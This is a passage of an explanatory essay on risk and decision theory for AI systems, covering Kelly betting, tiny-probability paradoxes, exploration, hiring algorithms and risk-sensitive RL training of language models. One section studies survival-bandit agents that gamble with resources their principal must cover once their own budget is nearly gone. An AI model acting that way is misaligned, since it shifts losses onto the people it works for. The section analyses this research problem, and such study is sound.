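Kelly's defenders can reply, as *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* does, that people who reject his strategy almost surely end up with less utility, by their own standard, in the long run. This is true but does not contradict Samuelson, because average utility can depend on the rare cases in which Kelly's bettor does badly. The paper also acknowledges that real horizons are often not very long.

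Samuelson is right that nobody is obliged to have log utility. But the two sides in this example disagree about whether to stake 10% or 20%, and neither recommends staking everything.

### Refusing one bet but accepting a hundred

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson describes offering some colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take 100 such bets. Together, the 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

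Samuelson called this the fallacy of large numbers. His argument works backwards from the last bet. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth he might reach. After 99 bets he would refuse the next one, so he must prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Adding bets does not remove risk. The standard deviation of the total rises from $150 for one bet to $1,500 for a hundred, and the largest possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000.

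The conclusion depends on the colleague refusing the single bet at every level of wealth. Someone with CARA utility and a risk-aversion coefficient above about 0.0048 per dollar would do so, and would also refuse the package, but not everyone is like this. Suppose someone counts each dollar below their present wealth as 2.5 times as important as a dollar above it. One bet is then worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250, or −25, so they refuse it. Two bets are worth ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500, or +25, so they accept. Ross and others found expected-utility maximisers who behave this way, and Samuelson's colleague may have been one of them.

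It can also make sense to accept one bet but refuse a hundred. *Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers with decreasing absolute risk aversion* proves that if risk aversion falls as wealth rises, a person needs more wealth to accept a larger package of bets. Someone with log utility needs only $200 to accept the single bet, but about $10,000 to commit to all 100, because with less they would be ruined if they lost every bet. With $5,000, they should take one bet and refuse the hundred.

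An AI system that makes many small decisions can reasonably be almost risk-neutral about each one if its owner could absorb the combined losses and the outcomes are independent. The outcomes are not independent if the decisions share a fault. If one wrong estimate affects 100 decisions, they behave more like a single bet 100 times as large.

### Averages over time and averages over people

The physicist Ole Peters and others developed a different approach, called ergodicity economics, which Peters set out with Murray Gell-Mann in 2016. If each player in a large group stakes 40% of their wealth on the 60% bet every round, the group's expected wealth grows by 8% a round. Yet any one player's wealth shrinks by about 0.2% a round in the long run, and almost everyone who keeps playing eventually loses nearly everything. A process is non-ergodic when the average over a group differs from the average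 over time in this way.

Ergodicity economists argue that a person lives through only one sequence of events and should therefore maximise growth over time. This means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when gains multiply, and expected value when they add up. They attribute the logarithm to the way wealth grows, not to how much a person enjoys money. *Analysis of Kelly-optimal portfolios* also states that the logarithm it maximises is not a utility function.

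This explains why the expected wealth of a group is a poor guide for one gambler. It doesn't answer Samuelson, though, because the cautious bettor above can know exactly how fast each plan would make her wealth grow and still prefer the slower one. A long-run growth rate also offers little guidance for a decision made only once. The approach is most useful to a designer as a reminder to check whether the system's gains add or multiply.

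### What an agent does when it might be stopped

For an AI agent, ruin can also mean running out of the resources it needs to continue its task. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a "survival bandit". In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs. In the survival version, each payoff changes the agent's budget, and the agent must stop if the budget reaches zero.

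The agent simply maximises its total expected reward, but the threat of stopping affects its choices in two ways. Stopping costs it all the rewards it could have earned later, which favours caution. It also never suffers a loss larger than its remaining budget, which favours gambling. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that the balance depends on the budget and the time left:

- With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward.
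- With a small budget and a long time left, it picks the action most likely to keep it going.
- With a small budget near the end, it picks the action with the best average gains and ignores how bad the losses could be.

Their example is an assistant whose user will leave if accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. A satisfied user adds 10 to the total, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral. It can give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise dissatisfies them, for an average of 7. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, which satisfies the user 95% of the time and otherwise makes them very dissatisfied, for an average of 4.5.

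With plenty of satisfaction in reserve, the assistant gives the moderate answer. With only 10 in reserve and one round left, it can lose no more than 10, so the moderate answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the extreme answer is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. It therefore gives the extreme answer. If it has little in reserve but a very long conversation ahead, it asks harmless questions until it has built up some trust. It switches from the extreme answer to these questions only once the conversation length reaches a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

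The agent's interests diverge from those of its principal, the person it works for, when the principal has to pay any losses beyond the agent's own wealth. In another of their examples, an agent with $1 chooses in each of three rounds between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The agent's best plan starts with the gold coin and gives it an expected $6.88, because its own wealth can never fall below zero. If the principal must cover the debts, the same plan leaves the principal with an average of $1.25, compared with $4 from choosing silver every time.

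In the assistant example, the principal can't prevent this by making the penalty larger, because an agent with 10 left loses 10 whether the penalty is 100 or a million. Rewarding satisfied users more would not help either, since the extreme answer produces the most of them. The principal can instead reward an outcome that the risky action never produces. Adding more than 8 to the reward for a neutral outcome would make the assistant ask for more detail. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that such an outcome doesn't always exist.

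A similar conflict arises when an agent and its principal have different time horizons. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may gamble with resources that its principal needs for years, so planning further ahead can make it more cautious.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models. With ten rounds, all five chose silver first. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told to take their time and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver. This is weak evidence, and they present it only as a qualitative illustration. In its ten-round answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right choice by faulty reasoning, because it counted the full $10 loss in the last round even though the agent could not lose that much. The theory is also limited because it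 assumes a single resource and an agent that knows all the odds.

### The devil's ticket

The player who stakes everything gives up a comfortable position for a 0.6% chance of a fortune. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to maintain consistently that some chances are too small to be worth taking, a view someone might hold even while accepting the player's gamble.

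You are on your deathbed, holding a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and he keeps multiplying the years by ten and reducing the probability by 0.1%. Every swap looks like an excellent deal. But after 50,000 of them, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you will almost certainly die that night.

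Suppose that a big enough increase in a payoff can always outweigh a slight reduction in its probability. Then for any certain payoff, there is a better gamble with a slightly lower probability and a larger payoff, a better one after that, and so on, until the probability is as small as you like. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain payoff.

Every theory must therefore be reckless, be timid or deny transitivity. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any certain payoff, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Under a *timid* theory, there are cases where no increase in a payoff, however great, can compensate for a tiny reduction in its probability. A theory that is neither must deny transitivity, which exposes a decision-maker to the kind of money-losing cycle described in the first section.

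An expected-utility maximiser is reckless if its utility has no ceiling and timid if it has one. Linear and log utility have no ceiling, so maximising either is reckless, even though a log-utility maximiser is cautious about betting everything. Someone with log utility who has 100 and keeps it whatever happens would give up a certain gain of 100 for a 1% chance of gaining a little over 1.3 × 10³². CARA utility has a ceiling, so someone maximising it is timid.

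Reckless theories have problems besides seeming foolish. Beckstead and Thomas use such a theory's rankings to construct a gamble, like the St Petersburg game, that the theory ranks above every one of its possible payoffs. Whatever the prize, the winner would want to exchange it for a new ticket. Given some very weak assumptions, anyone who follows a reckless theory must also prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff. Such a person can be exploited, as in the thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls Pascal's mugging, where a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. A reckless maximiser hands over the wallet if the promised reward is large enough to outweigh their disbelief.

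### The cost of a ceiling or a cut-off

A ceiling on utility prevents all this, but it produces odd choices near the ceiling. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring someone very close to it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine offering this person a coin toss that gives those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. They then offer to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years in exchange for one more second of misery on tails. The person must refuse, because the extra years add almost nothing to utility.

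Timid theories also have trouble with sequences of improvements. Suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves no one. Replacing the 1,000 lives with a 99% chance of saving 10,000 and a 1% chance of saving 999 surely makes the gamble better. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the gamble has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves no one. If every change was an improvement, this gamble must be better than the original, but a timid theory can imply that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives is no better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000.

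Another proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, and it goes back to Nicolas Bernoulli, who raised the St Petersburg puzzle. But anyone can divide an outcome into more specific, less likely ones. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless slightly different ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability. Ignoring each of them would mean ignoring the whole 50% chance.

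Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having it ignore only the extreme best and worst ends of a gamble, except to break ties. Even so, 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cut-off count for no more than one life with a probability just above it. The rule can also still favour long shots. With a cut-off of 0.00001, a big enough prize at a probability of 0.000011 beats any given certain payoff.

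A deployed system that ignores any risk below 1 in 100,000 will ignore a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing a patient. Over a million such decisions, that comes to about five deaths. An engineer who wants a cut-off should apply it to the total risk over the system's whole period of use, not to each decision.

### Wilkinson's defence of long shots

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends the reckless conclusion, at least for moral decisions. In its example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. The research has the higher expected value, however small the chance. Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson gives little weight to such intuitions because people reason badly about small probabilities. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint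 evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

Wilkinson's main arguments do not assume that expected value is the right rule. One starts from the principle that multiplying every value in two gambles by the same number should not change which is better. Suppose no prize, however large, makes a one-in-a-trillion chance better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If some prize at those odds is still better than saving one life for certain, the principle fails, because the gamble is no longer better once every value is multiplied by 1,000. If no prize is, then by the same principle no prize at those odds is better than any certain benefit, however small. There must then be two almost identical probabilities such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. He finds both results less believable than fanaticism.

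He also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to let events in ancient Egypt affect a choice today. This happens if they put a ceiling on the total value of the world, because the distance to the ceiling depends on how much good has already happened. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about distant galaxies.

These arguments are about moral value, which Wilkinson takes to increase in proportion to the number of good lives. He agrees that a further dollar can be worth less than the one before, so his argument is no reason to remove the upper limit on a trading system's utility for money. He also finds it reasonable for people to reject long shots when only their own lives are at stake, because they won't live long enough for the gamble to pay off. He thinks this matters less in moral decisions, because many people make them and some of the long shots will succeed.

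Others think the dispute asks too much of decision theory. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people can set the theory aside without being irrational when it leads to bad results. The philosopher Christian Tarsney prefers what a *Summary* of his work calls permissivism, which leaves some of these gambles unranked. A person can use judgement where a theory gives no answer, but a machine's designers would need to add a rule for choosing.

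Beckstead and Thomas suggest that some of our distaste for long shots comes from doubting the stated odds. That doubt is often justified in practice. A system can't learn from any amount of ordinary experience whether an event has a probability of 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁵, yet the expected value of a bet on it is a thousand times higher in the first case. A system that compares many such bets will tend to choose one whose probability it has overestimated.

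## Checking what the system learned: options it never tried and payoffs it overestimates

In most of the examples so far, the system was given the odds. A system that learns from experience has to estimate them, so it can make two opposite mistakes even with the right objective. It can stop trying a good option after a few bad results, or choose a bad option because a few good results made it look better than it is.

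Long shots are prone to both errors. The earlier option with a 1% chance of paying 5,000 is worth 50 on average. If a system tries it 100 times and uses the average payoff as its estimate, there is a 37% chance that it never wins and values the option at 0, and a 26% chance that it wins at least twice and values the option at 100 or more.

### Giving up on an option too early

Suppose option A has succeeded in 50 of 100 trials and option B in 2 of 5, although B's true success rate is 70%. An option with that success rate succeeds at most twice in five trials about 16% of the time. A greedy rule, which always picks the option with the best results so far, chooses A. As long as A keeps succeeding about half the time, its observed rate stays above B's 40% and the system never tries B again. Over the next 1,000 trials, it gets about 200 fewer successes than it would by choosing B.

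After bad luck with B, the greedy system stops choosing it and learns nothing more about it, so more experience doesn't correct its low estimate. If B had succeeded five times out of five, the system would have kept choosing it and discovered its real success rate.

The remedy is exploration, which means choosing an option partly to learn how good it is. One widely used method, the upper-confidence-bound rule, gives each option the score

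mean + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of trials so far and *n* is the number of trials of this option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the system tries the option more often. With 105 trials in total, A scores 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 and B scores 0.40 + 1.36 = 1.76, so the system tries B.

The bonus depends on how little the system knows about an option, not on how widely the payoffs vary, so it isn't a taste for risk. An option that has succeeded in 5,000 of 10,000 trials gets almost no bonus, even though each new trial is still a coin toss. A risk-neutral system with many decisions ahead has good reason to explore. Someone who began by regarding every success rate as equally likely would now give B a 34% chance of having a success rate above 50%. They should take A if they have one decision left, but with 1,000 left, a few more trials of B give up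 little compared with what they might gain.

Exploration can still waste trials. If B failed every time from now on, the rule would try it 15 more times before returning to A. The rule also learns slowly when an option rarely pays but pays a lot. The formula assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, so a designer has to divide every payoff by the largest possible one. If one option has a 1% chance of 5,000 and another always pays 15, their averages become 0.01 and 0.003, and the bonuses shrink below the 0.007 difference only after more than 500,000 trials of each option. Where one bad trial can kill someone or bankrupt the owner, a system should not explore this way at all.

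### Interviewing applicants the algorithm was unsure about

Hiring software usually ranks applicants by how closely they resemble people who succeeded before, so it learns little about anyone else. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested an alternative on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in business and data analysis. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their CVs alone, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

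Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Both estimated how likely the company was to hire an applicant after an interview. The supervised-learning algorithm picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring algorithm used an upper confidence bound, which added a bonus to the estimate for applicants whose education, work history or other characteristics were unusual in its data. Both then chose among applicants from 2018 and early 2019 in rounds of 100, updating their estimates after each round.

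The algorithms chose many people the company never interviewed, so nobody knows whether it would have hired them. Li and colleagues estimated these missing outcomes by giving extra weight to similar applicants who got an interview. For example, if recruiters interviewed 5 of every 100 applicants with a certain profile and the algorithm would have picked all 100, each of those 5 outcomes counts 20 times.

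This works only if the five are typical of the hundred, and they might not be if recruiters spotted something on a CV that the data left out. Li and colleagues could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters were spotting such things, the applicants who got past the strict ones should have done better at interview than those who got past the lenient ones, but they did no better.

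| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired after interview | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised-learning algorithm | 32% (estimated) | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% (estimated) | 24.3% |

Exploration reduced immediate yield by about five hires per 100 interviews, but the exploring algorithm still did far better than the human screeners. It also chose many more Black and Hispanic applicants, although nobody had told it to increase diversity. When Li and colleagues instead used a quota to make the supervised-learning algorithm's choices match the make-up of the applicant pool, its estimated hire rate fell to about 10%. They think this is because a quota forces the algorithm to pick a fixed number from each group in every round, however strong that round's applicants are.

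There is less evidence that exploration improved later choices. Over the 16 months, the supervised-learning algorithm's hire rate seemed to decline to the level of the exploring algorithm's, which held steady, but the estimates were too noisy to tell the two apart. Li and colleagues saw no sign of either algorithm learning in that time. They then ran a simulation in which Black applicants steadily improved until the company would hire all of them. The exploring algorithm detected this improvement much sooner, because the supervised-learning algorithm rarely chose any Black applicants to learn from.

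Li and colleagues also measured quality by the company's own hiring decisions rather than by how well people did the job. They had performance ratings for too few employees to draw conclusions about job performance.

### How rewarding the average can narrow a language model

A language model can lose good options during post-training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Training usually aims to maximise the average reward, which here is the proportion of correct answers.

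Suppose a model can solve a problem by two methods, and uses the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 3%. There is a 78% chance that the second method never appears in eight attempts. In that case, training strengthens only the first, and the model uses it even more often in the next round. This doesn't reduce the model's reward on this problem, because either method earns the full reward. But the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so it may also become less likely to try the second method on a problem that needs it.

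Researchers measure this narrowing with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. To estimate it, they usually collect *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of *k* answers contains at least one correct answer. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives the formula, in which C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*:

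pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

A model can improve at pass@1 while getting worse at pass@100. Suppose an untrained model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is over 99%. After training, it solves six of the problems 90% of the time and the other four never. Its pass@1 has risen to 54%, but its pass@100 has fallen to 60%. The untrained model is better for a programmer who can test 100 candidate programs, while the trained model is better for a patient who will get a single answer.

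Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when they compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem.

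With that many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They concluded that RLVR made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without giving them new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new solutions.

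### Whether the training taught anything new

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls at large *k* but dispute what this means. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on the problem can therefore hardly raise its pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of answers the model gives.

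Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight of its answers had failed, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

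So a model may have learned something new even if its overall score falls, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others. Chen and colleagues overstate how strongly one success in eight attempts shows that a model will solve a problem given many more attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 1% will produce at least one success in eight attempts about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 92%.

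According to other work from 2026, the losses fall mainly on problems the model could only just solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a model that has one wrong approach and one rare correct one. With few samples, training can commit the model to the wrong approach before the correct one appears. On problems it could never solve, the model has little ability to lose, but it also gains little because training has no correct answer to reinforce, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. That paper proposes adding outside structure, such as a curriculum, before relying on rewards.

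Training on easier problems may also help a model solve harder ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that long solutions fail because each step adds another chance of error. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 30-step solution about once in 800 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in five. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before. Whether this is a new ability or a more reliable old one depends partly on how "ability" is defined.

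The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the result of reinforcement learning depends on how close the original model is to solving the task. This training mostly sharpens what the model can already do, but it may produce new behaviour near the edge of the model's ability.

### Two remedies with opposite names

Two methods from 2025 replace the average reward with a risk-sensitive objective to try to prevent this narrowing. One objective is risk-seeking and the other is risk-averse, but both are meant to make the model explore more.

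Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) modify the standard method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, then makes better-than-average answers more likely and the rest less likely. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* shows that training to raise the average reward can lower the chance of picking the best option. Suppose a system picks an option worth 1 with a probability of 1%, an option worth 0.6 with a probability of 60%, and a worthless one otherwise. One step of ordinary training, with a step size of 1, raises the probability of the 0.6 option to about 66% and lowers that of the best option to 0.97%.

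The paper's method, RS-GRPO, uses the exponential objective with a positive coefficient, which gives the highest rewards more influence. With a coefficient of 8, the same step raises the probability of choosing the best option to about 1.05%. In an experiment with 100 options, the system started near an option with a reward of 0.6, while the best option had a reward of 1. With ordinary training it stayed at 0.6, but with coefficients of 4 or more it found the best option. Very large coefficients slowed learning.

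In a language model, this puts more weight on rare successes. Suppose 1 of 16 answers to a problem is correct. Without GRPO's optional rescaling, ordinary training gives that answer a weight of 0.94, and RS-GRPO with a coefficient of 2 gives it 2.14. If 8 of the 16 are correct, each gets 0.50 from ordinary training but 0.38 from RS-GRPO. The table shows some results, averaged over six mathematics tests.

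| Model | Before training: pass@1, pass@32 | GRPO: pass@1, pass@32 | RS-GRPO: pass@1, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7%, 30.5% | 21.4%, 37.5% | 21.3%, 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9%, 28.7% | 26.6%, 45.3% | 28.6%, 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8%, 38.4% | 27.7%, 48.1% | 30.3%, 53.1% |

RS-GRPO did not always restore what training had lost. With Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, it beat GRPO but still did worse than the original models at high values of *k*. It was also somewhat less reliable than GRPO. Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that RS-GRPO sometimes solved 8% of the problems that GRPO never solved, while 3% went from sometimes solved to never solved. But 3% of the problems that GRPO always solved became less certain, and only 1% went from less certain to always solved.

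*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes the risk-averse approach. It groups questions into bundles of five and scores each bundle by the number of correct answers. Training then concentrates on the lowest-scoring bundles, much as CVaR does, and ignores roughly the top fifth. Training makes the answers in weak bundles less likely, most strongly in the weakest, which leaves more probability for alternatives. Bundling also provides a training signal when the model fails every attempt at one question, because its answers to the others in the bundle still vary.

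A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.65% at pass@1 on six hard mathematics tests after training with RiskPO. It averaged 43.87% with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, and 40.41% with GRPO. The lead over DAPO is less certain than the two decimal places make it look. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, the model scored 33.3% with RiskPO and 26.6% with DAPO, a difference of two problems.

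RS-GRPO is called risk-seeking and RiskPO risk-averse because they compare different sets of outcomes. RS-GRPO compares answers to the same problem and favours the best, which on a hard problem is the rare correct one. RiskPO compares bundles of different questions and concentrates on the worst bundles, which contain the questions that are hard for the model. Both methods therefore move training away from questions the model already answers well.

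Ren and colleagues also tried a risk-seeking version of their method. It raised accuracy on easier mathematics problems from 52% to only 54%, while the risk-averse version raised it to 56%. It also sharply reduced the variety of the model's answers. This result does not count against RS-GRPO, because Ren and colleagues' risk-seeking version favoured the highest-scoring bundles, which contain the easy questions. Neither paper tested how the trained models choose between gambles, so we can't infer from either method's name how they would bet.

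### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Generating many options helps only if the system can recognise a good one. If its estimates are noisy, each extra option is another chance to choose one whose payoff it has overestimated.

Suppose ten options are each worth exactly 100. A system estimates each one separately, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 20. It picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages about 131, so the owner expects about 131 and gets 100. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. The overestimate grows with the number of options, and the highest of 100 such estimates averages about 150.

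In this example the owner is disappointed but has not chosen badly, because all the options are equally good. The system can choose badly when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a familiar option is worth 100 and an unfamiliar one is worth 90, and the system's estimates have standard deviations of 5 and 40 respectively. The system picks the worse option about 40% of the time, and when it does, its estimate of that option averages about 128.

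Overestimating payoffs makes a system look reckless even if it is risk-neutral or somewhat risk-averse. Long shots are hard to estimate, so they appear among the highest estimates more often than their true payoffs justify. Applying a utility curve to wrong probabilities does not remove the error, though it may hide some of it.

### How reinforcement learning spreads the error

Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. To update an estimate, the system takes the action, notes the immediate reward, and adds the highest estimate among the actions available next. Using the highest estimate introduces the optimiser's curse. If the next situation offers the ten options above, the system values reaching it at 131 on average, although it is worth 100. If ten earlier actions all lead to situations like this, and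 their estimates pick up new errors of the same size, the highest of those estimates will be about 162 on average.

A system that can act on its estimates will correct many of these errors, because when it chooses an overrated action, the payoff is lower than estimated and it lowers the estimate. In 2010 the computer scientist Hado van Hasselt proposed a more direct correction, called double Q-learning. It keeps two sets of estimates based on separate experience, and uses one set to choose an action and the other to value it. An action overestimated by chance in one set is unlikely to be overestimated as much in the other, so in the example the chosen action's estimated value averages 100. The method can undervalue a situation when the options' true values differ, because noise sometimes leads it to choose an inferior one.

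A system trained only on fixed data cannot correct its estimates by acting on them. Its designer can still split the data in two and use double Q-learning, but that adds no evidence about actions that are rare in the data. For example, a hospital may train a system on old records because it cannot let the system experiment on patients. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients recovered with the standard treatment, and all four patients who had an unusual treatment recovered. A greedy system recommends the unusual treatment. But if that treatment's true recovery rate is 70%, all four patients would still recover 24% of the time. With ten such treatments in the records, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them has four recoveries out of four. A neural network will even produce an estimate for a treatment that no patient received.

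Records can also mislead when recruiters interview only the most impressive members of a group. Li and colleagues give the example of theatre graduates. Suppose an algorithm would interview 50 of them, but recruiters interviewed only the five most impressive. The algorithm learns from those five and overrates the rest. More records of the same kind would not remove this error, because it doesn't come from random noise. An exploration bonus would add to the overestimate, and it would remain high because the algorithm had seen only five results. The comparison of strict and lenient recruiters gave no sign of this problem at the company, but another employer's data might well have it.

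### Shrinkage and pessimism

Shrinkage corrects an estimate by moving it towards the average for similar options, and moves noisy estimates further. If options' true values vary around 100 with a standard deviation of *s*, and an estimate has an error with a standard deviation of *e*, the corrected value is

100 + (estimate − 100) × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Suppose *s* is 20. An estimate of 140 with an error of 40 shrinks to 108, and an estimate of 120 with an error of 5 shrinks only to 119. The second option now ranks higher. If both bell-curve assumptions and the numbers in the formula are right, the owner's payoff will on average equal the corrected estimate.

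Shrinkage makes better use of the information without adding any caution about risk. But it makes estimates worse for options that really are exceptional. If an option is really worth 200, but the system's estimate has an error of 40, the corrected value averages only 120. The designer also has to decide which options count as similar, and a poor choice can pull the estimate for a promising new drug towards the average of drugs that have little in common with it. If every option has the same average and the same error, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged and corrects only the payoff the owner expects.

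A pessimistic method goes further by scoring uncertain options below their expected value. One simple version subtracts the bonus that the upper confidence bound adds. The table applies both versions to the examples in this section.

| Option | Observed success rate | With bonus added | With bonus subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| B: 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 1.76 | −0.96 |
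| Standard treatment: 800 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Unusual treatment: 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 2.86 | −0.86 |

Adding the bonus favours B and the unusual treatment, while subtracting it favours A and the standard treatment. Optimism makes sense when the system can learn from a mistake without serious harm, but pessimism is better suited to a system that must act on old data and cannot safely test its estimates. Conservative Q-learning, a method from 2020, applies this pessimism to reinforcement learning by lowering the estimated values of actions that the data do not support.

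The drawback of pessimism is the error this section began with. A pessimistic system will reject B even though B succeeds 70% of the time, and it will keep rejecting it until someone else collects more data. Like a person who avoids Ellsberg's unknown urn, the system is reacting to missing information rather than to a wide spread of payoffs, so it may still take a large gamble if the odds are well established.

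### What to check in the system's results

To detect overestimates, someone judging a system can compare the payoff it predicted for each option it chose with the payoff it got. If the predictions for the chosen options averaged 131 and the payoffs averaged 100, the estimates need correcting. Testing accuracy on all options together would miss this, because the errors of the ten options above average out to zero. The evaluator can also check how many observations each estimate is based on, and whether most of the system's favourites have very few.

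Missed opportunities leave no such evidence, since a system has no results for options it never tried. The owner has to create some by trying a few rejected options, chosen at random from those where a bad result would do little harm. An employer could interview a small random sample of the applicants its software rejected. A language model developer can compare pass@k before and after training, using the same problems and a large *k*, and check which problems the model has stopped solving as well as the overall score.

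## Comparing the system with how people take risks

People are the usual standard for judging a machine's risk-taking, but their own risk-taking is inconsistent. The same person may buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy, or refuse a gamble described in writing but accept it after trying it a few times. Calling a system more timid or reckless than people therefore means little unless we know which choices were compared and how the people learned the odds.

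### Why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky designed prospect theory to describe the choices people make, not the ones they ought to make. In their 1979 paper, *Prospect theory*, they changed both parts of the expected-utility sum. In their theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, often what they have now, instead of total wealth. They also multiply each value by a decision weight instead of a probability.

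Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted formulas to the choices of 25 graduate students. A gain of *x* has a value of *x*^0.88, and a loss of *x* has a value of −2.25 × *x*^0.88. The exponent makes each curve bend slightly, and the 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weight for a probability *p* is

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

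where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A gamble with a single prize is worth the weight times the value of the prize.

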